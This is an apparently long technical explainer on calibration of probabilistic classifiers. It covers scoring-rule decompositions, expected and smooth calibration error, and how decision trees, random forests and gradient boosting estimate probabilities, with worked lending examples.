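When two models sort cases into the same groups, the one with the lower loss is better calibrated. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) compares two models that sort eight cases into the same two groups of four, with three positives in the first group and two in the second. One model predicts 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, which gives a Brier score of 0.250. The other predicts 0.9 and 0.4, which gives 0.235. Both have a refinement error of 0.219, so the difference between their scores is entirely calibration error.

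A comparison between a model and a relabelled version of itself is almost as clear. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, relies on the fact that relabelling can never lower refinement error, so if the loss falls, calibration must have improved. However, refinement error can rise when relabelling gives different forecasts the same number. Replacing both 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.45 removes all the calibration error in the example but raises the Brier score to 0.2475.

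Correcting the average forecast does not necessarily calibrate the individual forecasts. In the example the average forecast is 0.55 and the base rate is 0.45, so a lender might subtract 0.10 from every forecast. This halves the calibration error to 0.01, but cases that had an accurate forecast of 0.2 now get 0.1. Kull and Flach call the part of the error that such a shift removes "adjustment loss", and note that some authors have described models as calibrated when only their averages were right.

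### Grouping loss and irreducible loss

Refinement error has two sources. Some outcomes remain uncertain even to someone who knows the true probability for every combination of features, and a model may also give the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ. Let q be the true probability given all the features. Kull and Flach's split becomes, for the Brier score,

refinement error = average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

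They call the first average "grouping loss" and the second "irreducible loss". Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast, averaged over the forecasts.

Suppose that a quarter of the cases given 0.9 in the example have a true probability of 0.4 and the rest have 0.8, for an average of 0.7. The variance in that group is 0.03. If everyone in the other group has a true probability of exactly 0.2, the grouping loss over all cases is 0.015. The Brier score is then

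0.205 = 0.02 (calibration) + 0.015 (grouping) + 0.17 (irreducible)

A reliability diagram shows only p and c, so it cannot reveal grouping loss. The weather forecaster who said 0.5 every day, when the chance of rain was always 0.9 or 0.1, would look perfect on it in the long run. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, calculate a grouping loss of 0.16 for the same probabilities, out of a Brier score of 0.25. They point out that each part of the loss needs a different remedy. Recalibration reduces only calibration error, and grouping loss falls only if the model makes finer or better distinctions. To reduce irreducible loss, the lender needs more informative features.

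How much loss is irreducible therefore depends on the available features. If the lender obtains applicants' bank statements but keeps its old model, the model's refinement error stays the same, but some of the irreducible loss becomes grouping loss because a better model could now remove it. Grouping loss is harder to estimate than calibration error because it depends on the true probability for each combination of features. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a more powerful reference model as a stand-in for that true probability.

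The size of a decision tree affects both calibration error and grouping loss. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows this with a small artificial problem in which the true probabilities are known and a tree learns from a few training cases. The table gives the results on the modern Brier scale.

| Tree | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
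|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| One split | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0.19 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.175 | 0.38 |

The single leaf mixes very different cases, and the largest tree bases each forecast on too few cases. The largest tree has the most leaves but not the lowest grouping loss, because leaves with the same prediction count as one group. All its leaves predict either 0 or 1, so it has only two groups, and they are worse than the two produced by a single split.

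### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the absolute gap between forecast and frequency:

ECE = average of |c − p|

In the main example, the mean absolute gap is 0.10, because the gap is 0.2 for half the cases and zero for the rest. This measure is easy to interpret, but the calibration error in the split uses the squared gap for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single proper loss has the absolute gap as its excess loss.

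To estimate ECE, analysts usually sort n test cases into bins, as for a reliability diagram. For a bin b with n_b cases, let ȳ_b be the fraction of positives and p̄_b the average forecast. The binned estimate is

binned ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Like the diagram, the estimate depends on the bins. If they are too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 40 per cent of the cases given 0.2 in the example had been positive, instead of 20 per cent. Both forecasts would then be wrong by 0.2, and the ECE would be 0.20. But with one bin for all cases, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.55, so the binned ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that with unlimited data, binning can lower the ECE but not raise it.

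With limited data, narrow bins overstate the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 forecasts, all different but all close to 0.5. Its true ECE is zero, but in ten bins of 100 cases, the frequencies differ from the forecasts by about 0.04 on average through chance. With 100 bins of ten cases, the average gap is about 0.12, and with one case in each bin it is about 0.5. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which, on a small data set, a perfectly calibrated model had a higher measured error than a mediocre one. A binned ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases.

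The cancellation in wide bins matters less if miscalibration changes gradually along the scale. Suppose the gap c − p changes by at most L for each unit of p. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that K bins of equal width then understate the average squared gap by at most L²/(4K²). With L = 1 and ten bins, the limit is 0.0025, an eighth of the calibration error in the main example. This limit covers only the loss of detail within bins, not the noise from small samples.

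Binning can also prevent the terms of the decomposition from adding up to the model's Brier score. Analysts often replace each forecast with the average in its bin before computing Murphy's terms. As Siegert explains, this splits the score of the averaged forecasts rather than the score of the original ones. He instead takes differences between actual scores, which gives terms that add up exactly.

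### Measuring the gain from relabelling on held-out data

The relabelling theorem lets an analyst estimate calibration error without bins, by fitting a relabelling and measuring how much it lowers the loss on cases not used for the fit. Separate cases are necessary because, if every forecast is different, an unrestricted relabelling can replace each one with its own outcome, which makes the refinement error look like zero. Bröcker later warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that even the ordinary decomposition on a single sample overstates how good a score recalibration could reach.

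In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues fit the relabelling on four fifths of the test data and measure the fall in loss on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth is held out once. An imperfect relabelling removes less loss than the best one would, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true calibration error. To cover ECE as well, they use a proper score that changes with the original forecast. Their preferred relabelling is a small gradient-boosted model.

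They tested the method on the forecasts of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers. So that the true calibration error would be known, they replaced the real outcomes with random draws from probabilities they had fitted to each model's forecasts. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same cases overstated the ECE in 69 to 98 per cent of the draws, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for estimators that used held-out cases. The held-out estimators tended to underestimate instead, and the preferred version typically recovered 84 per cent of the true ECE but only 37 per cent of the average squared gap. Binning with 15 bins of equal numbers of cases estimated ECE about as accurately as the preferred version. Many of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median ECE of only 0.012, which made their errors especially hard to measure.

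### A jump after a tiny change

ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change, and more data does not fix this. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a population with two equally common types of case, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that gives both types 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If the forecasts change to 0.499 for the negative type and 0.501 for the positive, each type forms its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the ECE jumps to 0.499.

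The decomposition of the Brier score also jumps, from all refinement error to all calibration error, although the score itself only falls from 0.25 to 0.249. This happens because mapping the forecasts 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1 would now remove all the error. Binning does not resolve the problem, because the binned ECE depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives 0.499.

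This problem may be rare in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) compared the binned ECE of trained image classifiers with a variant that adds noise to the forecasts and so changes continuously, and found that the two tracked each other closely. These were initial experiments on images, so they don't show how often the problem affects boosted trees on tabular data.

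### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error removes the jump by limiting how finely it distinguishes between forecasts. Choose a weight w(p) between −1 and 1 for every possible forecast, such that the weights of two forecasts never differ by more than the forecasts themselves. Multiply each case's outcome minus its forecast by the weight for that forecast, average over all cases, and ignore the sign. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that any permitted choice of weights can produce:

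smCE = max over w of |average of w(p(X)) × (Y − p(X))|

Without the limit on how fast the weights may change, the formula would give the ECE, because the best choice would be a weight of 1 wherever the forecast is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. For the two types with forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, the weight would have to rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.002. The limit allows it to change by only 0.002 over that distance, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. In the main example, where only the forecast of 0.9 is wrong, the smooth calibration error is 0.10, the same as the ECE.

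Gopalan and Hu prove that if a model's forecasts change by δ on average, its smooth calibration error changes by at most 2δ. Changes in the differences between outcomes and forecasts contribute at most δ, and changes in the weights contribute at most another δ. They also show that smooth calibration error is between half and all of the earthmover distance from the actual pairs of forecast and outcome to the pairs that would arise if every forecast were the true probability. The earthmover distance is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives further inequalities between smooth calibration error and ECE when frequencies vary continuously with the forecast.

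A decision with a sharp threshold can still depend on a tiny difference between forecasts. Suppose half the lender's applicants have a forecast of 0.099 and a true risk of 0.20, and the other half have a forecast of 0.101 and no risk at all. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0001. But the lender's threshold of 0.10 falls between the two forecasts, so it accepts the risky half, at an expected loss of 1,000 pounds per loan, and refuses all the safe applicants. The problem does show up in the ECE, which is 0.101.

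Gopalan and Hu state a theorem that makes this warning precise. For any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, someone who takes the forecasts at face value loses on average at most twice the ECE compared with someone who knows the best relabelling. For some decisions, the loss is at least about the square of the ECE. The lender's payoffs range over 10,000 pounds. When the forecaster halved the forecast risks for the two groups of applicants, the ECE was 0.05, which limits the lender's average loss to 1,000 pounds per applicant, and the actual loss was 400 pounds.

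## How single trees and random forests estimate probabilities

A split in a decision tree can separate two borrowers who have the same forecast, which relabelling cannot do. Most tree-growing programs choose among possible splits by measuring the impurity of the groups each split would create, using either entropy or Gini impurity. Each of these measures corresponds to a proper score.

### Entropy and Gini impurity

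If a fraction c of the training cases in a leaf are positive, c is the best single forecast for the leaf under any strictly proper score, and its average loss is H(c). For log loss, H(c) is the entropy, −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). For the Brier score, H(c) is c(1 − c). The usual Gini formula, 2c(1 − c), is the same quantity on Brier's original scale.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) traces the Gini measure to Leo Breiman and colleagues in 1984 and the entropy measure to Ross Quinlan in 1986. *Loss functions and tree splitting*, a set of lecture slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, proves both equivalences for any number of classes. The course also calls the separate vocabulary of impurity unnecessary and perhaps confusing.

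The value of a split is the fall in training loss. If a split sends a share a of the cases to the left, where a fraction c_L are positive, and the rest to the right, where a fraction c_R are positive, then

gain = H(c) − [a H(c_L) + (1 − a) H(c_R)]

A split might divide a node with 5 positives and 5 negatives into a left child with 4 positives and 1 negative and a right child with 1 positive and 4 negatives.

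| Group | Positives | Negatives | Forecast | Mean log loss | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| Left branch | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| Right branch | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| After the split | 5 | 5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.16 |

The gain is 0.193 in log loss and 0.09 in Brier score. The Brier score gain simplifies to a(1 − a)(c_L − c_R)², so a good split creates two large groups with very different frequencies.

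The error rate is a worse guide for choosing splits. Another split of the same ten cases might put 3 positives on the left and the other 2 positives with all 5 negatives on the right. Both splits misclassify 2 of the 10 cases, but the second has a lower log loss (0.419) and a lower Brier score (0.143) because its left branch contains only positives. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) attributes this weakness to the straight segments of the error-rate curve. The lender's split on missed payments doesn't reduce the error rate, since most applicants in both groups repay.

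Log loss and the Brier score can also rank splits differently. Suppose a node has 100 positives and 100 negatives. One split creates two groups of 100, with 25 and 75 positives. Another separates 36 negatives from the other 164 cases. The first split has the lower Brier score (0.188 against 0.195), but the second has the lower log loss (0.548 against 0.562) because log loss gives more weight to probabilities near 0.

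Researchers once disagreed about whether the choice of splitting measure matters. According to *Improved Information Gain Estimates for Decision Tree Induction* (2012), a 1989 analysis concluded that the choice affects a tree's size but not its accuracy, but two later papers found flaws in that analysis and a substantial effect on test error. *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an example where the choice also matters for numerical outcomes. The two sides of the best split have similar means but different distributions, so squared error is of little use in finding the split, while proper scores that evaluate the whole distribution find it.

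A greedy program may miss the best tree whichever score it uses. Suppose that borrowers default if they have exactly one of two warning signs and repay otherwise, and that the four combinations of signs are equally common. After a split on either sign alone, half the borrowers in each branch default, so the gain is zero, although splitting on both signs would predict every outcome. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a guide to a widely used Python library, explains that programs use greedy methods despite this risk because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable.

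### Pure leaves

Because H is concave, no split can raise the training loss, and any split whose branches have different frequencies lowers it. Frequencies in small groups nearly always differ by chance, so without a stopping rule the program keeps splitting until nearly every leaf is pure and predicts 0 or 1.

Suppose every borrower in some part of the data has a default risk of 0.10. If a leaf there holds five past borrowers, the chance that all five repaid is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. In that case the leaf predicts a default probability of 0, but one in ten of the new borrowers who reach it will default, and each default gives an infinite log loss.

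The Brier score stays finite but still suffers. If a leaf's forecast is the frequency among n random training cases with true risk q, its expected Brier score on new cases is

q(1 − q)(1 + 1/n)

With a risk of 0.10, the formula gives 0.091 for a leaf of 100 cases, 0.108 for a leaf of five and 0.18 for a leaf of one. A tree with one case per leaf would score twice as badly as a tree that left this group whole. Real leaves can do worse than this, because the program picks the splits that make the training cases look purest. Shaker and Hüllermeier credit Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan with pointing out in 2001 that the search for pure leaves makes the probabilities too extreme and that the small number of cases in each leaf makes them unstable.

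### Laplace smoothing and minimum leaf sizes

Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf. A leaf with k positives among n cases then predicts

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

or (k + 1)/(n + K) if there are K classes. A leaf with no defaults among five borrowers predicts 1/7, or 0.143, and a later default there costs a log loss of 1.95 instead of infinity. With no defaults among 50 borrowers the forecast is 0.019, so smoothing also separates pure leaves that rest on different amounts of evidence. It hardly affects large leaves: 30 defaults among 200 borrowers give 0.153 instead of 0.15.

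The imaginary cases pull every forecast towards one half, which is a poor starting point for rare events. The lender with a threshold of 0.10 would refuse everyone in the leaf where all five past borrowers repaid. A variant called m-estimation uses the formula (k + mb)/(n + m) to pull forecasts towards the base rate b instead. If m is 2 and b is 0.10, the forecast for the same leaf is 0.029.

A minimum leaf size prevents small leaves, but it makes the groups coarser and so increases grouping loss. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a minimum of five cases is worth trying, but one is often best for classification with few classes. A minimum of one may suit someone who needs only labels, but the best minimum for probabilities can be far larger. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, tuned the minimum for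 forests on three medical data sets of about 8,000 to 15,000 patients. The values with the best log loss were 8, 261 and 591.

### Averaging trees in a forest

A random forest grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the training data and has the same number of cases. At each split, the program considers only a random subset of the features, often about the square root of their number. Both steps make the trees differ. The forest's forecast for a case is the average, across all trees, of the class fractions in the leaves the case reaches.

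Some programs count votes instead. Each tree votes for the more common class in its leaf, and the forecast is the share of votes. If 30 per cent of the borrowers in every relevant leaf defaulted, averaging gives a default probability of 0.30, but every tree votes for repayment, so the vote share for default is 0. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulation in which a voting forest had the lowest possible error rate but gave "catastrophically poor" probabilities. This can happen because a forest of 500 trees classifies a case correctly if just 251 vote for the right class, but the accuracy of its probability also depends on the size of the majority. When all leaves are pure, the two methods give the same forecast because each leaf's fraction is already 0 or 1.

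Averaging helps most when the trees disagree. For any single case,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the trees − variance of their forecasts

Suppose that 3 of 10 trees give a borrower a default probability of 1 and the other 7 give 0, so the forest predicts 0.3. If the borrower defaults, the trees have an average Brier score of 0.7 and the forest scores 0.49. If the borrower repays, the scores are 0.3 and 0.09. The forest improves log loss even more, because some trees have an infinite loss whichever outcome occurs, while the forest's loss is 1.204 after a default and 0.357 after repayment. A forest has an infinite loss only when all its trees give the actual outcome a probability of zero.

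*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares a single tree with a forest on the Car Evaluation data, which has 1,728 cases, six features and four classes. In five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, the tree was slightly more accurate (91.7 per cent against 90.4), but its log loss was much worse (3.00 against 0.34).

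Liu and colleagues do not report the depth of the tree, the number of trees in the forest or any smoothing. But the tree's score is almost exactly what it would be if the tree always gave its chosen class a probability of 1. Software commonly replaces a probability of 0 with a tiny number to avoid an infinite loss. If that number is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, each error has a loss of 36.04, and an error rate of 8.33 per cent gives an average loss of 3.00. If the number were 0.001, the same predictions would score about 0.58. The comparison is good evidence that the tree was overconfident, but the size of the gap may be largely due to the number the software used in place of 0.

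### Why averages stay away from 0 and 1

A random forest averages its trees' predictions, so it predicts exactly 0 or 1 only if every tree does. If a borrower has almost no risk of default, the trees' errors are nearly all overestimates, because no tree can predict less than 0. For example, if 90 trees predict 0 and 10 predict 0.3, the forest predicts 0.03.

Averaging well-calibrated trees can also make the forecasts too moderate. In the lender's data, one split on missed payments gives forecasts of 0.18 and 0.02. Suppose that a second warning sign, such as a credit card at its limit, gives the same two forecasts, and that the two signs are independent among defaulters and among those who repay. The risk is about 0.30 for an applicant with both signs and about 0.004 for one with neither, but the average of the two one-split trees is still 0.18 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Shaker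 and Hüllermeier cite two studies from 2021 in which calibrating the members of an ensemble before averaging made the final calibration worse, sometimes worse than with no correction.

A deeper tree can put applicants with both signs in a separate leaf, but it has fewer cases per leaf. The pull towards the middle and the overconfidence of small leaves have opposite effects, so a forest's probabilities can be too moderate or too extreme.

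### Deep forests on training and test data

Barreñada and colleagues trained a random forest to classify ovarian tumours into five types. It separated the types almost perfectly on the training data, scoring 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.20, while logistic regression scored only 0.52. They were puzzled that the forest still did slightly better on test data, where its score fell to 0.56 and logistic regression again scored 0.52. Maps of the forest's forecasts showed "spikes of probability" around individual training patients. A spike around an isolated patient often does little harm, because few new patients fall in exactly the same place.

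The researchers then simulated 48 kinds of data with known probabilities. They trained forests on 200 or 4,000 cases, with a minimum leaf size of 2 or 20, and repeated each of the 192 combinations 1,000 times. They measured the spread of the forecasts by the calibration slope, which comes from a logistic regression of outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

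On the training data, the median slope was above 1 in every combination, from 1.10 to 19.4, so the forecasts looked too cautious even though the forests had nearly memorised the data. This happens because each training case appears in only about 63 per cent of the bootstrap samples, so about 37 per cent of the trees are grown without it. For example, a past borrower may have defaulted in an area where the risk is 0.10. If the trees are fully grown, those trained on that borrower predict 1 and the others predict about 0.10 on average, so the forest predicts about 0.67. For a similar borrower who repaid, it predicts about 0.04. A reliability diagram of the training data would show that everyone with a forecast near 0.67 defaulted, although a new borrower of the same kind has a risk of only 0.10.

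On test data, the median slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 and were almost uncorrelated with the training slopes. An analyst who wants to use the training data can instead take out-of-bag forecasts, which average predictions only from trees whose training samples excluded the case.

Larger leaves generally improved the ranking of test cases and raised the slope, but they did not always bring it closer to 1. More data did not always do so either. Forests whose probabilities were too moderate with 200 training cases gave even more moderate ones with 4,000. Barreñada and colleagues still advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. All their simulated data followed a logistic model, and they did not tune the forests in the simulations.

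### Tuned forests and larger forests

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested how tuning affects forests, using artificial data with two overlapping classes and known probabilities. Forests with a maximum depth of 4 were better calibrated than those with a maximum of 2 or 8. Forests of 500 trees also gave less noisy probabilities than forests of 5 or 50.

The study then used 30 real data sets of 130 to 14,980 cases each, with ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times. The default forest had 100 trees of unlimited depth. The tuned forest also had 100 trees, but a random search chose its depth, leaf size and other settings, including whether to use Laplace smoothing. The large forest had 500 trees and otherwise default settings. The table gives averages over the 30 data sets.

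| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned single tree | 0.844 | 0.110 | 1.084 |
| Default forest | 0.882 | 0.086 | 0.340 |
| Tuned forest | 0.874 | 0.088 | 0.302 |
| Large forest | 0.884 | 0.085 | 0.303 |
| Tuned boosted trees | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.281 |

Even after tuning, single trees had more than three times the log loss of the default forest. The tuned forest's average Brier score was slightly worse than the default forest's because of one data set of brain recordings, on which the tuned forest scored 0.200 and the default forest 0.068. Without that data set, the averages are 0.084 for the tuned forest and 0.086 for the default one.

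Adding trees mainly improved log loss. On the smallest data set, going from 100 to 500 trees lowered log loss from 0.740 to 0.319, while the Brier score stayed at 0.082. This could happen if all 100 trees were wrong on a few cases. But more trees cannot correct an error that the trees share. On artificial data with few features and heavily overlapping classes, both the default and the large forest gave probabilities that were too extreme, and tuning helped. Laplace smoothing improved the log loss and ECE of the default and tuned forests but worsened their Brier scores.

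Shaker and Hüllermeier also tried seven ways of correcting a forest's probabilities after training and found that none improved them consistently. They conclude that a well-tuned forest matches or beats the corrected ones. However, its advantage depends on the measure. One correction had a lower average ECE than the tuned forest (0.064 against 0.077), and another had a slightly lower log loss (0.292 against 0.302). The corrections were also at a disadvantage because they had only a tenth of each data set to learn from, or 13 cases in the smallest. The ECE figures are noisy because the researchers sorted equally small test sets into 20 bins.

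## How gradient boosting minimises any differentiable loss

A forest grows each tree independently, so adding more trees cannot correct an error that they all share. Boosting instead fits each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones. It needs only one or two derivatives of the loss for each training case, so the same program can minimise log loss, squared error or a loss the user has written.

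### Gradient descent on the predictions

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking many small steps, each in the direction that lowers it fastest. The steps usually change a model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, applied the idea to the predictions themselves. If the training data contain 1,000 borrowers, the model has 1,000 raw scores, and Friedman treats each as an adjustable number.

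The gradient g of a case is the derivative of its loss with respect to its raw score. In terms of the raw score F, log loss is ln(1 + e^F) − yF, and its derivative is

g = p − y

where p is the sigmoid of F. A borrower with a forecast of 0.10 has a gradient of −0.9 after a default and 0.1 after repayment. A step against the gradient raises the defaulter's raw score and lowers the other borrower's by a ninth as much. For squared error, ½(y − F)², the negative gradient is y − F, the ordinary residual. Log loss therefore leads to the same kind of update, with the residual measured on the probability scale.

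Adjusting every raw score separately would push each training borrower's probability towards 0 or 1 and give no forecast for a new applicant. Friedman therefore fits a small regression tree (a tree that predicts a number) to the negative gradients. The tree has to make the same adjustment for everyone in a leaf, and it also supplies an adjustment for applicants outside the training data. The full procedure is:

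1. Give every case the same raw score, chosen to minimise the training loss. For log loss this is the log-odds of the base rate.
2. Compute the gradient of each case at its current raw score.
3. Fit a small tree to the negative gradients by least squares.
4. Give each leaf the value that most reduces the loss of its cases.
5. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the raw scores, and return to step 2.

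Least squares makes the search for splits fast, but the leaf averages it produces are not always the best adjustments, so Friedman keeps the tree's groups and recomputes the leaf values from the loss. For absolute error, each negative gradient is 1 or −1, so the tree separates predictions that are too low from those that are too high, and each leaf then adds the median of its residuals. For log loss, no formula gives the best leaf value exactly, so Friedman approximates it with a single step of Newton's method, which also uses the second derivative. He concluded that the approach can minimise "any differentiable loss" for which these steps are feasible.

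### The learning rate

The fraction in step 5 is the learning rate. Friedman tested it in a simulation with 5,000 training cases and trees of 11 leaves. With a learning rate of 1, log loss on separate data was lowest after 20 trees and then rose. With a rate of 0.125, it was lowest after 570 trees, when it was a quarter lower than the minimum at a rate of 1. Lower rates brought little or no further improvement, although the smallest might have needed more than the 1,000 trees he allowed.

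Multiplying the finished model by a single factor helped only marginally, so the benefit of small steps must come from how they change the later trees. In 2001 Friedman still called the reason a mystery.

### Leaf values from two derivatives

Chen and Guestrin (2016) described XGBoost, a boosting library used in 17 of the 29 winning entries to machine learning competitions that Kaggle's blog described in 2015. XGBoost uses the second derivative of the loss, the Hessian h, both to choose splits and to set leaf values. Chen and Guestrin credit this second-order approach to earlier work by Friedman and colleagues.

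If a leaf adds w to the raw score of a case, the loss of that case changes by approximately

g w + ½ h w²

Let G be the sum of the gradients in the leaf and H the sum of the Hessians. XGBoost also charges a penalty of ½λw² for each leaf, to discourage large adjustments. The total for the leaf is then

G w + ½(H + λ) w²

Its derivative with respect to w is G + (H + λ)w, which is zero at

w = −G / (H + λ)

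At this value the total is −½ G²/(H + λ). A leaf is therefore most useful when its cases need adjustments in the same direction, since their gradients then add up instead of cancelling. The gain from a split is the improvement from two leaves minus the improvement from one:

gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

The subscripts refer to the left and right branches, and γ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf.

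To find the best threshold for a feature, the program sorts the cases by that feature and moves the threshold past one case at a time. Each move transfers only one gradient and one Hessian from the right-hand sums to the left-hand sums. If some cases are missing a value for the feature, XGBoost tries sending them down each branch and keeps the better choice. On very large data sets, it tests only thresholds at percentiles of the feature, weighting each case by its Hessian.

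Minimising a loss other than log loss requires changing only the calculation of g and h in these formulas. For ½(y − F)², for example, g is F − y and h is 1, so without a penalty the leaf value is the average residual.

### One round on ten cases

The example from the discussion of entropy and Gini impurity had 5 positives and 5 negatives. Suppose all ten cases start at a probability of 0.5, which is a raw score of 0. For log loss the Hessian is p(1 − p), so every case has h = 0.25. The gradient is −0.5 for a positive and 0.5 for a negative. With λ = 1, γ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.3, the earlier split gives the following results.

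| | Left leaf | Right leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 |
| G | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| H | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Leaf value, −G/(H + λ) | 0.667 | −0.667 |
| New raw score | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| New probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Observed frequency | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Before the split, the gradients sum to zero, so the gain is ½(2.25/2.25 + 2.25/2.25) = 1. The average log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.638. An ordinary decision tree with the same split would immediately predict 0.8 and 0.2, giving a log loss of 0.500.

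The boosted forecast falls short of 0.8. A probability of 0.8 requires a raw score of 1.386, but the quadratic approximation is minimised at a score of 1.2, or a probability of 0.77. The penalty reduces the score to 0.667, or a probability of 0.66, and the learning rate then reduces the score to 0.2.

Later trees can close the gap. If every tree makes the same split, the left leaf's forecast is 0.59 after two rounds and 0.745 after ten. It approaches 0.8 because G is zero only when the forecast equals the frequency. As long as the trees keep the same groups, the penalty and the learning rate slow the approach but don't change the limit. Stopping after a few rounds leaves these forecasts too moderate.

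The penalty matters most in small leaves. A leaf with 400 positives and 100 negatives has the same mix as the left leaf above, but its value is 1.19 instead of 0.667, because λ is negligible beside an H of 125. In this respect λ works like the imaginary cases of Laplace smoothing. At a forecast of 0.5, a penalty of 1 adds as much to the denominator as four cases. Because p(1 − p) is smaller for rare events, the same penalty equals about 11 cases at 0.10 and about 101 at 0.01, so it shrinks leaf values more strongly.

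For the lender's leaf with five borrowers who all repaid, an unsmoothed tree predicted a default probability of 0. A booster that starts from the base rate of 0.10 has G = 0.5 and H = 0.45 in that leaf, which gives a leaf value of −0.345. Adding the full value lowers the forecast to 0.073, while a learning rate of 0.3 lowers it only to 0.091.

### Log loss and the choice of splits

Chen and Guestrin liken their gain to the impurity measures of ordinary decision trees. For the first tree the connection is exact, because all cases still have the same forecast p and so the same Hessian. Without penalties, the gain from splitting n cases simplifies to

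gain = n a(1 − a)(c_L − c_R)² / (2p(1 − p))

where a is the share of cases sent left and c_L and c_R are the frequencies in the two branches. This is the fall in the Brier score multiplied by a number that is the same for every possible split of the group. A program that trains on log loss therefore chooses the splits of its first tree by Gini impurity, not by entropy.

In the earlier example of 100 positives and 100 negatives, separating 36 negatives from the rest was the better split by entropy, while splitting into two groups of 100 was better by Gini impurity. The gain formula gives 22.0 for separating the 36 negatives and 25.0 for the even split, although the first could reduce total log loss by 28.9 and the second by only 26.2. The approximation undervalues the pure group because that group's best raw score is minus infinity, far from the starting point. Later trees can still separate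 the 36 negatives.

Not every library uses the Hessian to choose splits. CatBoost, another boosting library, scores splits with first derivatives alone on a CPU and offers second-derivative scores only on a GPU, according to the *Score functions* page of its documentation. Friedman also used first derivatives to choose splits. He noted that his method and LogitBoost, a second-order method from 2000, use equivalent formulas for the leaf values but can choose different splits. First-derivative scores favour branches with similar numbers of cases, while second-derivative scores favour branches with similar totals of p(1 − p), which can put a few uncertain cases on one side and many confidently predicted ones on the other.

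### Which losses qualify

"Any differentiable loss" promises more than second-order libraries deliver. XGBoost's *Advanced Usage of Custom Objectives* sets these conditions for a user's own loss:

- It must be smooth and twice differentiable.
- It must be convex.
- It must be a sum of separate terms, one for each row of data.
- It must accept any raw score, positive or negative.
- If the model makes several predictions for each case, the Hessian must not contain terms that link them.

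The share of wrong predictions fails the first condition because it changes only when a forecast crosses the decision threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and every leaf would get a value of zero. Absolute error has a useful gradient, but its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so H cannot be used to determine how far to move. Friedman's medians avoid this problem because they do not depend on H.

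In expected calibration error, each case's contribution depends on the outcomes of other cases with the same forecast, so the error is not a sum of separate terms for each case. A lender therefore cannot use it directly as the loss in XGBoost.

Convexity has to hold on the scale of the raw score, and the Brier score loses it there. As a function of p, the score (p − y)² is convex. After the sigmoid, its Hessian for a positive case is

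h = 2p(1 − p)²(3p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 1/3. Take a borrower with a forecast of 0.10 who defaults. The gradient is −0.162, which correctly calls for a higher raw score, but the Hessian is −0.113. Without a penalty, −g/h would lower the raw score by 1.4. XGBoost clips negative Hessians, which prevents such reversals, but its documentation warns that the resulting model will probably fit the loss poorly.

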